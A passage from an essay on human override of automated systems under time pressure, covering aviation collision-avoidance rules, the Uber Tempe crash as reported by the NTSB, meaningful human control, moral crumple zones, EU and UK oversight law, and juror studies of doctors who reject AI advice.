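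A reversible command can have irreversible effects. A hospital can reconnect a server after ten minutes, but a patient may have needed the records on it during that time. Attackers could also provoke an agent into repeatedly blocking real customers, with each block staying within the limits. The envelope therefore needs a cap on the number of actions as well as the size of each one. Ghanem adds that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions are often impossible to undo. Examples include the harm the Cruise car did to the pedestrian and a crack in the reactor's lining.

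### Cases nobody foresaw

The main objection to all these rules is that the people who write them can't foresee everything. Cruise's engineers had apparently not prepared the car for a person trapped underneath after a collision of that kind. Whoever wrote the TCAS rule presumably wasn't thinking of anti-drone equipment. In such a case, a person on the spot may see at once that the rule is about to do harm, and it seems absurd to make her follow it.

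But she would have to recognise the exception in the same few seconds, and people often see exceptions that aren't there. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and people notice 80 percent of those cases but also wrongly make an exception in 5 percent of ordinary ones. In 100,000 cases, letting them depart from the rule would prevent 80 mistakes and cause about 5,000. Letting them do so is worthwhile only if following the rule in an exceptional case is more than about 62 times as harmful as breaking it in an ordinary one.

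EUROCONTROL describes how a reasonable-sounding exception nearly caused a collision. A Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were on converging paths at the same level. The 747's pilot mistook another crew's instruction for his own and had begun to descend when TCAS told him to climb. He could see the DC-10, and his airline's procedures allowed pilots to trust their eyes over an advisory, so he kept descending. The DC-10's crew was following an advisory to descend. The 747 passed about 10 metres beneath the DC-10, and a violent last-second manoeuvre injured passengers and flight attendants.

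This is a reason to choose exceptions carefully rather than to have none. A ground-proximity warning or an engine failure makes a good exception because a pilot can recognise it quickly and seldom mistakes it. She can't be nearly as sure that the lights she sees belong to the aircraft TCAS is tracking, or which way that aircraft will turn. International rules also leave the captain responsible for whatever action will best avoid a collision, so a pilot facing a new kind of situation still has some room to depart from an advisory.

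People can also revise a rule between emergencies. After Überlingen, engineers improved TCAS to reverse its advisories more reliably when one crew flies the wrong way. Cruise changed its software within weeks of its accident. But learning from failures is a poor safeguard if the first failure could be catastrophic. If the Soviet Union had launched its missiles automatically after any satellite warning, nobody could have corrected the rule the next day. A rule for such cases should require independent confirmation, such as from ground radar, before anyone takes an irreversible step.

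## What makes an override legitimate, and who answers for it

A person may override a machine in a case that no rule covers, and people will later ask whether the override was legitimate. They may be asking whether it was likely to be right given what the person knew, whether the person had the authority to make it, or whether someone can answer for it afterwards by giving reasons and accepting the consequences.

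An override can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose a hospital pump calculates a drug dose and delivers it automatically.

- A visitor who happens to be a pharmacist sees the pump giving ten times the dose on the label. She switches it off and leaves without telling anyone. She was very probably right, but she had no authority, and nobody can find her to ask why she did it.
- A doctor with full authority over the pump cancels a correct dose because the beeping annoys him. The whole ward shares one login, so the hospital can't tell who did it.
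- A student who isn't allowed to touch the pump misreads the label and stops a correct dose. She reports it at once and explains herself to the patient. She answers for an override that was neither right nor authorised.

A short deadline affects these three kinds of legitimacy differently. The hospital can decide months earlier who may stop a pump, and whoever stops it can explain the decision the next day. Only the judgement has to be made before the deadline.

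Someone who answers for an override has to explain it as well as accept blame. Pozzi and colleagues write that accountability depends on being able to reconstruct for the patient the reasons behind a treatment. "The machine recommended it" and "I had a bad feeling" are both weak reasons. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the missile warning, later said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

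### Does a deadline make an override illegitimate?

A critic of hurried overrides could argue as follows.

1. An override is legitimate only if others can test the reasons for it.
2. When a person has only seconds to act, nobody can test her reasons.
3. So an override made in seconds is not legitimate.
4. Nobody should make an illegitimate override, so she should let the machine proceed.

The first premise is attractive because a patient shouldn't lose a treatment to a doctor's mood. But it could mean that others must be able to test the doctor's reasons at some point, or before the doctor acts. If it means "at some point", the second premise is false, because people can test reasons in advance or afterwards. If it means "before the doctor acts", the first premise is too strong, because it would condemn a surgeon who clamps a bleeding artery without waiting for a colleague to agree. The argument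 seems to work only because it switches between the two meanings.

Many reasons can be tested long before an emergency. When the nurse Adam Hart refused to give fluids, he relied on a general claim about failing kidneys, which any kidney specialist could have tested years earlier, and on a catheter that anyone in the room could see. An organisation can also test people in a simulator or measure how often their overrides are right.

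Advance testing helps much less when the override rests on a hunch or the situation is new, so those overrides have to be reviewed afterwards. *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023) quotes two professors who advise emergency physicians to record why they rejected a computer's recommendation. One of them, Dean Sittig, says the record should show that the doctor saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. A mistake would then be an error of judgement rather than simple carelessness. Sittig also says that clinicians override more than 90 percent of the alerts from most decision aids, so fully justifying each override would take a lot of time away from patients.

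Reviewing an override has weaknesses too. It comes too late to help the patient, and reviewers who know the outcome tend to think it was obvious. They can reduce this bias by asking how often that kind of reason is right, whatever happened in this case. The person who overrode the machine may also have made up her reason afterwards, which is less likely if she noted it at the time.

The final step of the argument fails even if the earlier ones hold. Letting the machine proceed is also a choice that needs reasons, and nobody can test those in a few seconds either. The critic may reply that engineers tested the machine beforehand, but if advance testing counts for machines, it counts for people too. The argument then supports only a more modest claim, that when a machine has a good record on similar cases and nobody has tested the person's judgement, she should override it only for a reason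 that others can check.

### A machine that nobody can contest in time

The same argument also applies to the machine's own decisions. A decision that seriously affects people is legitimate only if somebody can contest it. Nobody can contest a decision that a machine carries out within a second, so a machine shouldn't act that quickly without a person's approval.

Airbags are a counterexample, because they inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash and no sensible driver would want to have to give permission first. Engineers have tested them, regulators have approved them, and an injured driver can sue the manufacturer afterwards.

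Even so, a machine is easier to test than a person, because engineers can run the same software on a million recorded cases, while a nurse gets tired and can't repeat a shift. But a machine's mistakes also spread further, since a software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same night, while one nurse's bad rule of thumb harms only her own patients. And a machine can't accept consequences, so a person or a company has to answer for it.

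Contesting a decision afterwards is also worth much less when the harm is permanent. A bank can unfreeze an account, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. The Montreal Declaration makes an exception for some urgent decisions, but holds that only humans may decide to kill. This rule protects the victim less than it seems to, because a person who approves a strike within seconds gives the victim no more chance to contest it than a machine would.

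### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to Liu and Xu. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an act if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, a driver who would have braked for a child meets the first condition, unlike one having a seizure.

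Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions for a whole system, including the people in it.

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designed or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

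Neither condition requires a person to be operating the machine. An airbag can meet both if it inflates only in serious crashes and an engineer understands how it might fail.

Suppose a car announces that it will change lanes in three seconds unless the driver presses a cancel button. If she cancels unsafe lane changes more often than safe ones, her veto helps the system track the reasons for and against changing lanes, though imperfectly. The veto contributes nothing if she cancels both at the same rate.

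The button helps even less with tracing. Nobody can learn in three seconds what the car's sensors tend to miss, so the driver has to know it already. If the carmaker has trained her well, she may meet the tracing condition. If it hasn't, an engineer may still meet it, but then the engineer should answer for a bad lane change. A three-second veto can therefore be part of meaningful human control but can't provide that control alone, and some systems could be under meaningful human control without any veto.

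One objection is that this stretches the word "control", since the driver may have none in the ordinary sense. That seems right, though the theory is mainly meant to identify who is responsible. Another objection is that the conditions are hard to measure. Liu and Xu report that the concept has no agreed definition, is not yet part of international humanitarian law, and has been criticised by the United States as subjective and ambiguous. They also cite a 2019 definition that requires people to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". If "informed" means having evaluated the machine's decision, this would rule out most three-second vetoes.

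### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator with only limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and its makers. Her main examples were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public attention focused heavily on the operators and pilots.

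A short veto window can easily create a moral crumple zone, even if no one intends it. The company can point out that a person had the power to stop the machine, and a log will show that she didn't use it.

Elish warns about misplaced blame, but operators are sometimes at fault, and her warning doesn't show that the blame is misplaced in a given case. Operators who expect no blame may also take less care. But an organisation can hold an operator responsible for what she could control without excusing the people who gave her so little control. To judge a particular case, we need to know what the operator could have noticed and done in the time she had.

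### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. This account follows that of the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console. |
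| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle". |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible. The software suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert. |
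| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends. An alarm sounds as the car prepares to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |

The car detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company's training prepared operators for such pedestrians.

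Uber added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, so the car planned only a gentle slowdown, although harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

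For Vasquez, this was almost a silent failure, because the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement.

But Vasquez could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down.

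The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds shows that Vasquez could have prevented the crash, but not that a typical attentive supervisor would have. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, but expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An attentive operator might therefore have spent the first second or two waiting for the car to brake, as some of the drivers on the test track seem to have done.

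Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also included Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB called long periods of distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which suggests that Uber should have expected them.

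### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so a neighbouring county's attorney decided whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Polk recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

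Shepardson reported for Reuters that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. One of them argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

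Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she had real control and neglected it for much of the drive. She can't plead that she had only seconds to decide, since she could have put the phone away at any time. Uber can't plead lack of time either, because it chose the one-second pause, the single operator and the disabled brakes long before that night and could have considered each one carefully. It seems fair that Vasquez had to answer for the crash and unfair that nobody at Uber faced a criminal court, though Polk may have had good legal reasons that weren't in the letter.

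The theory of meaningful human control leads to a similar view. The car's software failed the tracking condition because it couldn't respond to people crossing roads between crosswalks. Uber tried to make up for this with a human operator. She knew how to operate the car, and the NTSB found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash. But engineers and managers were the ones who understood why the software didn't respond to emergencies for a second, so much of the responsibility should trace back to them.

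After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking active, ended the pause, put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Uber's original design relied on a person to catch whatever the software missed. Many laws and policies rely on people in the same way. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person using the algorithm.

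Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green's first criticism is too broad if it means that people never catch errors. The intensive-care physicians in the simulated ward stopped most of the dangerous doses, though they were not working to a deadline. Defenders of oversight can also say that a committee can't intervene in the moment. A person on the spot may be the only one able to respond to something nobody foresaw, even if she usually fails.

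But under Green's proposal, the organisation can keep her, though it must find out how often she succeeds before counting on her. A test for emergencies would have to give her only as much time as she would have in a real one. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would stop MCAS would probably have failed such a test. A company that gets a bad result can still keep the override, but shouldn't describe it as the main safeguard.

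### What European law requires

Under the current text of the EU AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in "a safe state". Two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for police and border authorities.

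Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have. A stop button that works for three seconds is hard to reconcile with the word "effectively", but courts will have to decide that, and they can't do so soon. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the article was due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

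Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the new dates. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, though the Commission may limit it where a product's rules already give equal protection.

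Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety laws, including the UN rules on takeover requests. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds. It may not cover many AI agents either. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents aren't necessarily high-risk systems under the Act, and that its oversight duties suit them poorly because agents are meant to work largely without people. Many companies may contribute to one agent, which also makes it hard to say which of them should answer for it.

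The 2018 Montreal Declaration isn't law. Its phrase "where time and circumstance permit" sensibly allows an airbag to inflate without approval. But it doesn't distinguish a physical deadline from an imposed one. A hospital that gave each doctor ten seconds per alert could say that time didn't permit a human decision.

### The person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who can take over a car but isn't driving it. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, she generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, and the company behind the feature answers to the regulator. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If she hasn't responded to a takeover request by the end of the transition period, she becomes legally responsible for the driving again. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme working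 in the second half of 2027.

The Act would prevent many moral crumple zones because it doesn't require someone who is allowed to look away to catch a failure that comes without warning. It wouldn't have protected Vasquez, whose job was to watch an unfinished test system, and it doesn't protect drivers of Level 2 cars.

It also gives the user-in-charge a reason not to object. If she sees a hazard that the car seems not to have detected and grabs the wheel, she becomes the driver and is as legally responsible for her steering as any other driver. If she does nothing, she keeps her immunity. Most people would surely still try to save a pedestrian, but a cautious lawyer might advise them not to intervene when in doubt.

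In many US states, the sudden-emergency doctrine offers some protection to a person who acts quickly and badly in an unexpected emergency that she didn't cause. She has to act only as a reasonable person would in the same emergency, with as little time to reflect. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on this, because the ordinary test of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

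Under this doctrine, a driver whose car suddenly swerved towards a wall would have a good defence if she steered the wrong way. The doctrine would help a distracted test operator much less, since her job was to watch for sudden failures and she chose to look away. An emergency physician might fall somewhere in between, because she trains for emergencies but may not have trained for a dangerous recommendation from a normally reliable system.

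### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. Doctors often fear that following unusual AI advice will expose them to a lawsuit, but these experiments suggest that following it can protect them. That may not be true in countries where court-appointed experts decide who was at fault, so the researchers designed a cross-national randomised trial to find out.

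Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one of the American experiments, in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality. In one case, the abnormality was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports that 72.9 percent of participants held the radiologist liable when an AI system had flagged the bleeding, compared with 50.0 percent when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent.

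The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the extra blame came from disagreeing with a machine that turned out to be right. Some of that blame may be fair, because a flag is a reason to look again. But jurors learn of an override only after a patient has been harmed, and never see the many false flags the radiologist rightly rejected. ACEP Now (2022), a magazine for emergency physicians, similarly warned that a doctor who wrongly follows a computer's reading of a heart trace will be held liable, but one who wrongly rejects its warning of a heart attack may be even harder to defend.

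If doctors know this, some will follow alerts they believe to be false because they are afraid to override the machine, even when they have full authority to do so. Patients would then undergo needless scans and treatments, and the human check would lose much of its value.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong seems to help the defendant. When participants learned that half of the system's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleeding fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, slightly below the figure for cases where the AI had missed it too. The participants only read short descriptions, while a real jury would hear experts from both sides. Still, a dispatcher sued for ignoring one of Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts would want the court to know that most of them were false.
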